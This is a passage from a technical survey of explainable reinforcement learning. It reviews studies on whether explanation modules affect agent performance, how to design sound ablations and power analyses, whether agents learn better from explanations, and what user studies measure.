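Participants' preferences did not follow their accuracy. They preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones and showed no clear preference between the path-based ones and those written from states and actions. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but could have been right for another agent, and they liked it anyway.

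Language models also hallucinate, stating false facts about the situation. Basing the explanations on paths made this much rarer. Hallucinations had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the agent's next move, and they lowered preferences only in the comparison with the template. Participants' reports of errors were not significantly related to the real ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. However, the study was too small to settle this. By their figures, the odds of reporting an error when there was one could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to ten times the odds when there was none.

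### How much to leave out

People do not always want short explanations. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 82 people saw pairs of explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. Participants chose the more helpful explanation in each pair, then said which properties had guided them. They preferred a lot of information to a little, and explanations of the agent's whole strategy to those of single actions.

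This is evidence about what people like in one simple world, where the best next move was usually obvious. Van der Waa and colleagues note that explaining a single move may have seemed trivial for that reason, and they did not test what participants had understood. Saulières reports that later studies often combine reward decomposition with another kind of explanation. The extra information does not always help. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), people judged which rewards an agent preferred. Those who saw both reward decomposition and a summary of the agent's behaviour did no better than those who saw reward decomposition alone.

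The stronger objection to short explanations is that they can leave out rare cases. Suppose a self-driving car brakes for animals, which appear in one of every 10,000 states. A surrogate tree with no test for animals can still match the car's choices in 99.99% of states. If a tree did include that test, pruning the least-used tests first would remove it early, and checking the return after each cut would restore it only if an animal appeared during the check.

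One remedy is to measure agreement separately in the states where the choice of action matters most. To select decisions worth explaining, Lu and colleagues look for critical states, in which the best action's Q-value exceeds the second best by at least 10% or 15%. Measuring a surrogate's agreement in those states would reveal the missing test for animals, as long as the test data included animals. Similarly, Farooq and Iqbal suggest that people inspecting a large tree extract only the branches that lead to likely collisions, which leaves 8 to 15 nodes to read.

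## Whether an explanation module changes performance

How much an explanation module can change an agent's performance depends on how it connects to the agent. Lu and colleagues meant their masks to explain the agent, but in Q-Mask the masks also limited what the agent could learn. Other explanation modules have less influence.

| Connection | What passes from the module to the agent | Possible effect on the agent |
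|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing | None, apart from using up computing time |
| Shared layers | Changes to the layers that both use | Better or worse internal features |
| On the path to action | The module's output | More or less information to act on |

A module can have more than one of these connections. Researchers control the connection through layers by controlling gradients. A network weight's gradient measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss, and training uses it to adjust the weight. If researchers block the gradient where the module takes input from the agent, training on the module's loss adjusts only the module's own weights.

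### Modules that only read from the agent

Yau and colleagues' belief maps do not affect the agent, because a separate network learns the map and the agent still acts on its Q-values. FastSVERL, which learns Shapley values, does not affect the agent either, because its networks cannot change the agent's weights or actions. Beechey and Şimşek trained it alongside a DQN agent, with both learning from the same stored experience, but they did not compare the agent's return with that of an agent trained alone.

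The quality of the explanations is more at risk than performance. In the version of Mastermind with 53 states, the explanation error was low at the start. A random policy's actions don't depend on its inputs, so the correct credit for every feature was close to zero, and the untrained explanation network's output was also close to zero. The error spikes described earlier came as the policy improved, and more explanation updates per policy update reduced them.

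Extra explanation updates help the estimated credits keep up with the policy. Suppose the correct credit for the robot's key rises by 0.1 with each of five policy updates, and each explanation update removes a tenth of the remaining error. With one explanation update per policy update, the estimated credit is 0.37 too low after the fifth policy update. With ten explanation updates per policy update, it is only 0.05 too low. FastSVERL has a second source of delay because the network that outputs the credits learns from another network that also lags behind the policy.

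More updates did not always help. In a grid world with seven states, they made little difference to explanations of the agent's actions. The errors were already small, and Beechey and Şimşek suggest that the remaining errors may have come from something else, such as old data in the buffer.

Extra updates also take time. If each took as long as a policy update, running fifty for every policy update would make training take about 51 times as long. With a fixed computing budget, an agent with a read-only module could end up performing worse than an agent without one because it had less training.

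### Modules that share layers with the agent

When a module shares layers with the agent, training usually minimises a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{agent}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{module}}$$

The coefficient $c$ sets how much the module's loss counts. Suppose the gradient of the agent's loss for one weight in a shared layer is 2, and the gradient of the module's loss is −6. If $c$ is 0.01, the total gradient is 1.94, and the weight changes almost as it would without the module. If $c$ is 0.5, the total gradient is −1, and the weight moves in the opposite direction.

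A module can also improve the layers it shares with the agent, because it can have a training target at every step even when rewards are rare. For example, training on these targets might lead the layers to detect a key before the agent has received any reward for using it.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, reported higher scores from an agent that splits its expected return into two or three parts. They built it on Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. The network predicts probabilities for each part and combines them. With two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the probability that the total is $v$ is

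$$P(Z = v) = \sum_u P(Z_1 = u)\,P(Z_2 = v - u)$$

For example, suppose $Z_1$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $Z_2$ is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The formula treats the parts as independent. They usually are not, but a version that allowed for dependence performed much worse.

Unlike Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents, this one receives only the total reward, so it could learn to split that reward in a meaningless way, such as half and half. To discourage this, the loss includes a term that is lower when the network predicts different total returns for the actions that are best for each part.

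Lin and colleagues' agent outperformed Rainbow, on average over three training runs, in six Atari games with several sources of reward. In Seaquest, one part of the reward was larger when the submarine surfaced to rescue divers and refill its oxygen, and the other was larger when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen.

Their ablations suggest that the split contributed to the gain. Performance fell noticeably without the term that keeps the parts different. A simpler explanation would be that each part has fewer possible values to predict than Rainbow's total does (25 or 17 instead of 51). Performance also fell when they kept the term and gave each part all 51 values, although we might have expected a larger network to make little difference or help. Lin and colleagues chose games that suited the method, so the result may not extend to games with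 a single source of reward.

Splitting an agent's value estimates can be useful even if it doesn't improve performance. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022) split the critic's estimates by type of reward in soft actor-critic, an off-policy method. They report performance similar to that of the original algorithm, and they used the separate estimates to find design faults in agents and environments.

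Joint training went worse for Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), whose *CrystalBox* explains controllers for computer networks. CrystalBox normally trains after the controller is finished. The researchers designed it to work without changing the controller because they expected operators not to accept a loss of performance. It learns to predict the future total of each type of reward, and might show, for example, that a video-streaming controller chose medium quality because high quality would make the video stall.

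Patel and colleagues then tested whether training CrystalBox and the controller together would produce better explanations. The controller adjusts how fast a sender transmits data, and its reward depends on throughput, delay and lost data. They varied the coefficient on CrystalBox's loss from 0.01 to 0.5. When the controller's loss dominated, the controller did nearly as well as one trained alone, but CrystalBox's predictions got worse. When CrystalBox's loss counted for more, the controller got worse and the predictions did not improve.

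Patel and colleagues suspect that the predictor's targets were too noisy. Each target is the total from a single stretch of play, and these totals vary widely. Joint training also keeps changing the policy that produces them. This would explain the poor predictions but not the damage to the controller, which probably came from the shared gradients. Training the predictor and controller side by side with gradients blocked between them would separate the two problems. If the predictions were still poor, the changing policy would be the likely cause.

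The difference in targets may also explain why Lin and colleagues' agent did better. Only the total of its parts has a target, which is the same one Rainbow would have used. Apart from the term that separates the parts, the split therefore doesn't train the shared layers for a second purpose, whereas CrystalBox's loss does.

In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained a network to act in a grid world and answer questions about it. Separate output modules, or heads, answer different kinds of question, such as which cells the agent can reach within a given number of moves, how far away a cell is, and which of two goals is better. All the heads share the layers that process the state, but the policy does not use the answers. The table compares three ways of training the network.

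| Training | Return | Overlap with truly reachable cells | Average error in path length | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0.89 | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% |
| Questions only | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% |

The overlap is the number of cells in both the predicted and true sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the network marks four of the five reachable cells and no others, the overlap is 0.8.

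Zakershahrak emphasises that the network trained only on questions answered questions about its world almost perfectly but acted badly. Its poor performance is not very surprising, since its training left out the loss that teaches the agent to collect reward. The comparison between control-only and combined training is more relevant to how explanation affects performance. Adding the questions lowered the return by 0.07, or about 8%. A separate network for the questions would have avoided this drop, but it would have revealed nothing about the layers the policy uses.

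Zakershahrak also removed components of the network one at a time. Replacing the specialised heads had the largest effect, lowering the overlap by 0.18 and the return by 0.04. The other changes moved the return by 0.02 or less. These differences are hard to distinguish from chance because they are smaller than the 0.03 margin reported for the full network's return.

### Modules on the path to action

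In 2022, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, set out five requirements for a method of explaining agents:

- **Grounded:** it describes the agent in terms that mean something to people.
- **Flexible:** it can produce explanations in many forms, such as categories or sentences.
- **Minimally interfering:** it has little effect on how the agent trains and performs.
- **Scalable:** it works on a network of any size without much extra human labour.
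- **Faithful:** it describes the agent accurately, ideally in a way that people can check by intervening.

A common approach is to train a decoder, a network that translates the agent's memory into readable terms. Roy and colleagues argue that decoders do well on every requirement except faithfulness. The agent does not use the decoder's output to choose its actions, so changing that output cannot change what the agent does. Like the probes in Sokoban, a decoder shows that the memory contains some information but not that the agent uses it.

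Feeding the decoder's message back to the agent does not solve this. The message contains only information already in the agent's memory, so the agent can earn just as much reward by ignoring it.

Their solution, Causal Self-Talk (CST), sometimes takes the memory away. It replaces the agent's current memory with the one from the start of the episode, $m_0$, but keeps the latest message, $z_t$. The next memory is then

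$$m'_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_0)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $f$ is the part of the network that updates the memory. Anything the agent learned earlier in the episode can now reach it only through the message. Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use it:

- **CST-RL** resets the memory during play, and the agent learns to earn as much reward as it can from there.
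- **CST-MR** uses recorded play. It trains the network to rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset, by minimising $\lVert m'_{t+1} - m_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
- **CST-PD** also uses recorded play. It trains the network to give the same action probabilities after a reset as it gave with its memory intact, both at once and over the following steps.

Learning from recordings avoids disturbing the agent while it plays, though the extra loss can still change its network.

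CST was tested in Dax Ducks, a task set in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with one of four invented names: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. The agent starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and can read a duck's name only by entering its room and looking at it. Touching any duck ends the trial, but the agent is rewarded only for touching the one named in the instruction. The names have a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials, so remembering them usually helps. The message gives the room where the agent expects to find each duck, and training compares these predictions with the ducks' true locations.

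Roy and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Correlational faithfulness is how well the message predicts which room the agent will visit next. To measure causal faithfulness, they picked a room at random, inserted a message that the requested duck was there, and recorded whether the agent went to that room. An agent that ignored the message would go there about a quarter of the time.

Ordinary decoders and CST had similar correlational faithfulness, so people who only watched the agents could not have told the two methods apart. The decoders had almost no causal faithfulness, even when their messages went back to the agent. All three kinds of CST increased causal faithfulness substantially, and CST-RL increased it most. The researchers could also help CST agents by inserting the ducks' true locations after a shuffle.

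The effect on performance is less clear. Roy and colleagues report that all agents achieved a similarly high return. But when the message was a sentence about one duck instead of a list of all four, CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning or failed to make the message causally faithful. At least one version therefore failed the requirement of minimal interference.

The test of causal faithfulness is also limited because the researchers had to reset the agent's memory to make an inserted message effective. The result shows only that a CST agent can act on its message when its memory has been reset. With its memory intact, the agent might still act mainly on that memory, and the message would then be an accurate report but not the cause of the action.

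### Policies that see only the explanation

In a concept-based policy, the explanation is the policy's only input. One network turns the state into a short list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the door is open", and the policy uses this list to choose an action. If the concepts leave out something important, the policy can't use it.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, limit this loss by choosing concepts that separate states with different Q-values. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference in any action's Q-value between two states with the same concepts. If the concept network makes no mistakes, the best policy that uses these concepts loses at most

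$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that sees the full state.

This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose the robot's concepts identify its cell but not whether it has the key. The largest difference is then for moving right from B, which has a Q-value of 10 with the key and 4.58 without it, so $\epsilon$ is 5.42. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,084, but no policy in the robot's world could lose more than about 20. A robot that starts in A would lose nothing, because the route through D works without the key signal.

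In CartPole, Raman and colleagues found that agents with only two concepts scored at most 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept networks with 85% accuracy limited the score to 43, but three concepts with 95% accuracy allowed a score of 77. In MiniGrid, a small world with a key and a door, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93. The same accuracy was not enough for near-optimal play in Pong or for controlling blood glucose in a simulated patient. Training curves in MiniGrid suggest that more accurate concepts mainly sped up learning, while additional concepts raised the best score the agent could reach.

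When the policy acts on an explanation module's output, people can also correct the agent as it runs. If the concept network wrongly outputs that a door is closed, someone can change that output, and the policy will act on the correction. In simulations that corrected half the concepts, agents using concepts chosen by Raman and colleagues' method earned more reward than agents using concepts chosen in other ways. The difference ranged from 0.5% in Boxing to 87% in MiniGrid.

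*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) takes its concepts from the agent's own network. It sorts a trained agent's internal activations into 64 groups, then trains a new policy that sees only the number of the current group. Replacing this number with another changed the new policy's move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, so the groups affected its choices. The groups have no names, so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

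Pravetz concluded that the module did not measurably hurt performance in Go on a 7-by-7 board. An agent trained with PPO won 99.1% of its games with the module and 98.5% without it. A DQN agent won 64.1% with the module and 54.5% without it, but the version without the module was still making random exploratory moves during the test.

These win rates are weak evidence that the module preserves skill at Go. Pravetz also built a module for an agent that had learned by imitating a Go program. That module put every position in the same group, so its policy could not respond to the board, yet the agent won 98% of its games. When Pravetz applied the method to Breakout, where the policy had to respond to a moving ball, agents with the module played no better than random.

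### Testing what a module does

Comparing agents with and without an explanation module cannot show why their returns differ, because the module adds gradients, parameters and information about its targets all at once. A sound ablation needs four versions of the agent, all given the same amount of experience and tuned with the same effort. The returns in the table are invented.

| Version | Average return |
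|---|---|
| No module | 200 |
| Module with gradients blocked | 200 |
| Module with shared gradients | 215 |
| Module of equal size with shared gradients and shuffled targets | 212 |

Blocking the gradients leaves the agent's return at 200, as expected for a read-only module. If the return had differed from that of the agent without a module by more than chance, the researchers would have needed to look for a programming error, such as a gradient that still gets through.

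Sharing gradients with the explanation module adds 15 points, but it still adds 12 when the module's targets are shuffled. Shuffling gives each state another state's target, so the module has the same size and the same range of targets but can't learn anything true about any particular state. Most of the gain must come from something other than the content of the explanations. For instance, a noisy extra loss might stop the network from fitting its recent experience too closely.

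Such a test would help interpret Zakershahrak's result. If shuffled answers also lowered the return by 0.07, training the shared layers on any extra task might interfere with control. If they lowered it much more, learning true answers would have offset part of the harm from the extra task.

Blocking gradients does not isolate an explanation module if the agent still uses the module's output to choose actions. Researchers should add a version of the agent that receives messages taken from other states. This would show whether the agent benefits from what the messages contain or only from having a larger network.

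In off-policy learning, an explanation module that slightly changes the policy also changes the data in the replay buffer, which affects later updates. To measure the module's effect on the network alone, researchers can train every version on the same fixed buffer. They also need ordinary training runs, because developers want to know the combined effect.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

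Suppose researchers train ten agents with a module and ten without it. Both groups have an average return of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is

$$0 \pm 2.10 \times 20 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0 \pm 19$$

where 2.10 is the multiplier for two groups of ten. The researchers could correctly report no significant difference, yet the data are compatible with a module that lowers the return by 19, nearly a tenth, or raises it by as much.

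Small losses are also easy to miss. If the module really lowered the average return by 10, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference less than one time in five. With three runs per group, as Lin and colleagues had for each game, the interval would widen to about plus or minus 45, so only a large effect would be detectable.

The same problem applies to reports that performance stayed "similar". Roy and colleagues averaged their faithfulness results over five to ten training runs per method. If the returns came from the same runs and varied as much as in this example, an agent could have lost a tenth of its return without the difference being statistically significant.

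To show that a module is harmless, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. In the example, ruling out a change of more than 10 takes at least 32 runs per group, even if the two averages are equal. Ruling out a change of more than 5 takes about 125 runs per group.

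## Whether agents learn better from explanations

Some researchers deliberately use explanations to train agents, whereas explanation modules affected learning only as a side effect. The explanations can come from a teacher, another agent or an analysis of the agent's own mistakes. Agents trained this way have often scored higher. The explanations may have taught them something, but the gains could also come from the extra information or practice involved. A teacher's explanation contains facts that the reward leaves out, another agent's explanation passes on what that agent discovered, and an agent that returns to its mistakes practices more. As with explanation modules, a fair test compares the explanation with a random or irrelevant one that provides the same extra information or practice.

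### Explanations from a teacher

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to find the odd one out of four objects. In the 2D version, the objects varied in colour, shape, texture and position. One object was unique in one respect, such as being the only green one, and all the other features came in pairs. The agent had to consider all four objects, since any three could include several that looked unique. It received a reward of 1 for touching the right object. In the 3D version, size replaced shape, and the agent often had to compare objects from memory because its view was limited.

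During training, the program that ran the environment produced two kinds of explanation. A property explanation described the object next to the agent, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. A reward explanation came after the agent chose an object and gave the reason that choice was right or wrong, for example that the object was the only striped one. The agent's network had an extra output that learned to predict these sentences word by word. The policy shared layers with this output but did not take the sentences as input, so the agent needed no explanations after training.

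Suppose an agent picks a red triangle and gets no reward. The lack of reward shows only that the choice was wrong. The explanation adds that some of the other objects are also red and some are also triangles. To predict this explanation, the network has to detect colours and shapes and compare them across objects, and the policy can then use the same features.

| Task | Correct, with explanations | Correct, without |
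|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experimenting, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experimenting, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

A random choice among four objects would be right 25% of the time. In 2D, agents without explanations learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but learned little about shape and texture. When only position and colour could matter, they learned as fast as agents with explanations.

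In the experimenting tasks, only one feature counted in each episode, and the agent had to find out which. In each of three practice trials, it could change the colour, shape or texture of one object. The fourth trial allowed no changes and was worth ten times as much. In a hard practice trial, two objects might be red and two blue. The agent could turn one red object blue and pick up the other red one, which was now unique. A reward would show that colour counted. During training, the reward explanations named the feature that counted, but in tests the agents had to work it out from their rewards.

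### What the controls rule out

The explanations gave agents extra supervision, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether any extra supervision would work as well. They did only two or three training runs for each control, but the main differences were large.

- **Irrelevant explanations:** Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations gave no benefit. The extra loss was therefore not enough by itself.
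- **Explanations unrelated to the agent's behaviour:** Some agents predicted true sentences about the room that took no account of what they were doing. They learned the 2D task slowly and did not learn the experimenting tasks at all.
- **Reconstructing the screen:** All agents in the main 2D comparison also learned to reproduce their visual input, which is a much larger source of supervision. It was not enough without explanations, and agents with explanations did well without it.
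- **Practice with properties:** Some agents spent half their episodes finding an object with a named property, such as a red one. This hardly sped up learning of the main task.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the explanations' content even better. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn the reward using any of these features. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents without explanations chose the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents whose explanations mentioned only shape chose the unique shape 87.5% of the time. Those given only texture explanations chose the unique texture 86.2% of the time, and those given only colour explanations chose the unique colour 95.5% of the time. The three groups with explanations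 had the same rewards and the same kind of extra task, so the difference between them must come from the feature their explanations named.

These results show that not just any extra supervision would work, but simple labels might work as well as sentences. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting the same features without language would probably work as well. They also cite a 2020 study by Tulli and colleagues that found no benefit from explaining actions in a simple symbolic task, perhaps because the explanations did not refer to the task's structure.

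### Why predicting worked better than reading

According to the paper's text, agents that received the explanations as input gained nothing from them, but according to a figure caption, they did better than agents without explanations. Receiving explanations as input also weakened the benefit of predicting them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a network can easily ignore an input, and that if the same sentence is both input and target, the network can copy it without learning about the task. In the basic tasks, a reward explanation arrives after the agent has chosen, so reading it cannot improve that choice. But predicting it changes the network's weights, which the agent keeps for later episodes.

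This may not hold for other kinds of learning. Hase and Bansal found in 2021 that models doing language tasks benefited from retrieving explanations but not from predicting them.

The explanations in these experiments describe the task and the agent's choices, not how the agent's network made those choices. The program that wrote them had no access to the network, so it would produce the same sentence about a striped object whether the agent had compared textures or made a lucky guess. A trained agent could also predict the right sentence after choosing the object for another reason.

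### Explanations from another agent

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, passed explanations from one agent to others. Their agent has a neural network and a small memory of states that the network evaluates badly. In each state, it finds the closest memory and combines the two value estimates:

$$V = \beta\,V_{\text{memory}} + (1-\beta)\,V_{\text{network}}$$

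The weight $\beta$ approaches 1 as the state gets closer to the memory. If the memory's value is 10, the network's is 4 and $\beta$ is 0.75, the combined estimate is 8.5.

To produce an explanation, the researchers ran the trained agent once more and recorded each memory it used, with the memory's value and the action taken. They kept one entry per memory and dropped those with a $\beta$ below 0.5. This left a short, ordered list of key states and the action to take in each. New agents received the list from the best earlier agent. Whenever a new agent came close enough to a listed state, it took the listed action and used the listed value.

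Such a list can replace a lot of exploration. Suppose a new robot in the world with the locked door receives a single entry: in B with the key, move right, value 10. When it first goes up from E, its Q-learning target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is the true value even though the robot has never reached the exit.

In two grid worlds, groups of 12 new agents given a list from an agent trained for 1,000 episodes solved the task in about 250. Lists from earlier in that agent's training also sped up learning but usually lowered final performance. In the mountain car task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 50 agents with lists learned faster and earned more reward on average than 50 without. The best agents in the two groups did about equally well, so the lists helped more agents find a known solution but did not lead to a better one.

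Blakeman and Mareschal also tested a "shuffled" explanation, a random selection from the memories that the best agent had used in its final run, the same length as the real list. In the grid worlds, agents given random selections did only slightly worse than agents given real lists and learned much faster than agents given no list. In the mountain car task, they did substantially worse than agents given real lists.

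Careful selection therefore mattered in the harder task. But even the random selections came from a successful agent, so this control does not separate the benefit of an explanation from that of being given good actions and values. The new agents also benefited from earlier exploration that the comparison does not count. Finding the best earlier agent took 12,000 episodes in each grid world and 50,000 in the mountain car task. Blakeman and Mareschal attribute much of the gain to this exploration and to the stored values. A useful comparison would have been to put the best agent's recorded steps in the new agents' replay buffers, which would have passed on its discoveries without an explanation.

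### Finding and repairing decisive mistakes

An agent can also learn from an analysis of its own failures. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, fitted a statistical model to recorded episodes to estimate how much each step contributed to the final result. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes how they used it to repair a policy:

1. Take the episodes that the agent lost, and find the most important steps in each.
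2. Try a fixed number of random actions at those steps.
3. If an action turns the loss into a win, store it in a table with its state.
4. When the agent later meets a stored state, use the stored action. Otherwise, follow the original policy.

The explanation shows which steps to search, but the better actions come from trial and error. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and each searched step gets ten tries. Searching every step takes 1,000 tries, while searching the five most important takes 50. The repair stores the better actions in a table and leaves the network unchanged, so an entry for one state doesn't change what the agent does in similar states. According to the survey, success depends heavily on the number of tries and the size of the table.

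Later methods retrain the policy instead. StateMask trains a mask network to find the steps at which random actions would do the most harm, then resumes training the agent from those states. However, an agent trained only from those states can overfit. In a simulated driving task, this training lowered the average reward from 10.30 to 7.62.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore started only some episodes from critical states and the rest from the usual starting points. It also gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Starting a quarter or half of the episodes from critical states worked best. To test the explanation, the researchers repeated the procedure with random states from the agent's own episodes in place of the critical states. The table gives average final rewards. The malware score is the percentage of altered programs that evaded a detector.

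| Task | Before | More ordinary training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
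| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Altering malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

The agents given random states are the fairest comparison because they also got extra training, new starting points and the exploration bonus. In the first four tasks, which use simulated robots, random states produced 86% to 94% of the full gain, so the explanation added little. The explanation mattered much more in the other four. Random states gave only about a fifth of the gain in driving, and in network defence they left the agent worse than before. The malware result is less certain because the difference between random and critical states is about one standard deviation.

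RICE therefore shows that extra practice and exploration do not account for all of the gain in driving and network defence. The results show that the mask network picks good places to practise, but not that it explains why the agent fails. Cheng and colleagues point out that a state can be critical even though the agent already acts correctly there, in which case practising in it teaches the agent little. They suggest also using errors in the agent's value estimates to choose states. Restarting from the states with the largest errors would test whether the explanation is more useful than this simpler signal.

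The method needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state and an agent that already visits most of the useful states. It retrains the agent with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. To refine a Hopper agent trained off-policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), the researchers first trained a new policy to imitate it. More SAC training did not get the agent past its plateau, but switching to PPO helped, so the change of algorithm may account for part of that agent's improvement.

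### Explaining why an agent falls short

A step can be important because the agent did something right, but *UTILITY* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) looks specifically for mistakes. It uses recorded behaviour from a SAC agent that has stopped improving, and its explanation has two levels.

At the high level, one approach uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function $\hat r$ that would make the behaviour optimal. It then compares $\hat r$ with the true reward $r$. For example, if a robot always walks into the pit, $\hat r$ might give the pit a reward of 5 when the true reward is −10.

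At the low level, they score each action by how much worse it is than the best alternative:

$$l(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

The Q-values use the true reward and assume that the agent keeps its present policy afterwards. Suppose our robot goes from A to B to E and then right into the pit, but would move right from B if it ever had the key there. In E, going up has a value of 8 and going right −10, so going right scores 18. Going down from B without the key scores 0, because every move from there has a value of −10 under the robot's present policy. The score therefore correctly places the mistake in E.

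Liu and Zhu then retrain the agent with a limit on how much it can use the highest-scoring actions, and with a new reward:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \theta(s,a)\,\big(r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the true return. With $\theta = 0.5$, the reward for the pit would become −10 + 0.5 × (−15) = −17.5, making the pit even less attractive.

They tested the method on simulated robots that received their rewards only every 20 steps. The table gives average returns over five runs.

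| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAC agent | 383 | 193 | 135 | 68 |
| Limit on mistakes only | 422 | 210 | 176 | 75 |
| New reward only, without $r - \hat r$ | 611 | 255 | 191 | 77 |
| New reward only, with $r - \hat r$ | 696 | 289 | 211 | 88 |
| New reward and limit | 716 | 318 | 243 | 106 |

The full method raised returns by 55% to 87%, and by 20% to 48% when the agent received rewards at every step. It also beat RICE in all eight comparisons.

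Much of this improvement did not depend on the high-level explanation. Learning a new reward without $r - \hat r$ produced 45% to 74% of the gain from the new reward in the table, and 32% to 62% when rewards came at every step. A learned reward can guide the agent between the rare true rewards even if it contains no analysis of the agent's mistakes. The rest of the gain may come from the explanation, or from the formula, which limits the possible rewards that training has to search. Using an $\hat r$ from a different agent would keep the formula and test whether it matters whose mistakes $\hat r$ describes.

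The control for the low-level explanation was weaker. Liu and Zhu made agents avoid RICE's critical states instead of the mistakes, and returns fell below the original agent's in seven of eight tasks. But some critical states lead to success, so avoiding them would probably lower returns. A limit on randomly chosen actions would have been a fairer comparison.

The higher returns do not show that the explanations are correct, though Liu and Zhu also treat them as evidence of this. Returns rose even when the new reward left out the high-level explanation. The same behaviour can also fit many goals, so a useful $\hat r$ may not be the goal the agent learned to pursue.

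### Training with a causal world model

Yu and colleagues used the same causal model to explain agents and to train them. They repeatedly collected real experience, updated the causal graph and its equations, simulated short stretches of play and trained the policy on the results. These agents learned faster than agents without a model in CartPole and in LunarLander with discrete controls, and they reached higher returns in the marine-building task. In LunarLander with continuous controls, final returns were similar, but learning was more stable.

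To separate the effect of the causal graph from that of simulated experience, Yu and colleagues also trained agents with two dense models, in which every variable could depend on every other. One used the same kind of networks as the causal model and differed only in its graph. Agents with dense models performed about as well as those with the causal model. The gains therefore came from having a model to simulate experience, not from the sparse graph that makes the causal model's explanations readable. A sparse graph gives each prediction less information, and Yu and colleagues wanted to know how much this would reduce performance.

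## What people learn from explanations

Most explanations of agents are meant for people, but researchers seldom check whether people learn anything from them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* cites a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. Many existing studies ask people only for their opinions.

### What user studies measure

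In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call on researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation. Ratings show which explanations people prefer, and they can depend on who the raters are and how the questions are worded. Yet researchers often treat high ratings as proof that an explanation works, without testing whether it does what they designed it to do.

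Gyevnar and Towers consider two such jobs. One is debugging, which means checking an agent before release or finding out why it failed. The other is teaming, where a person works alongside the agent. The first four measures in the table are for debugging, the next two are for teaming, and time applies to both.

| Measure | What people do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next move | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term aims |
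| Goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Requires a separately trained agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to achieve in its next few moves | Researchers don't agree on what a sub-goal is |
| Counterfactual | Find a change to the state that would change the action | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Team score | Complete a task with the agent | Teams can score well without explanations |
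| Conflicts | Avoid getting in the agent's way | Hard to measure |
| Time | Answer or finish quickly | Very noisy |

Other studies ask people to choose the better agent for a task, which also tests how well they know the task.

Measuring understanding by asking people to predict an agent's actions limits which explanations researchers can test. "The robot will go right because its key opens the door" contains the answer to a question about the next action, so a fair prediction task has to leave it out or ask about a different state. The question must also test whether people understand the agent itself. Qian and colleagues tested only whether people could read a surrogate tree that imitates the agent.

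### Predicting what an agent will do

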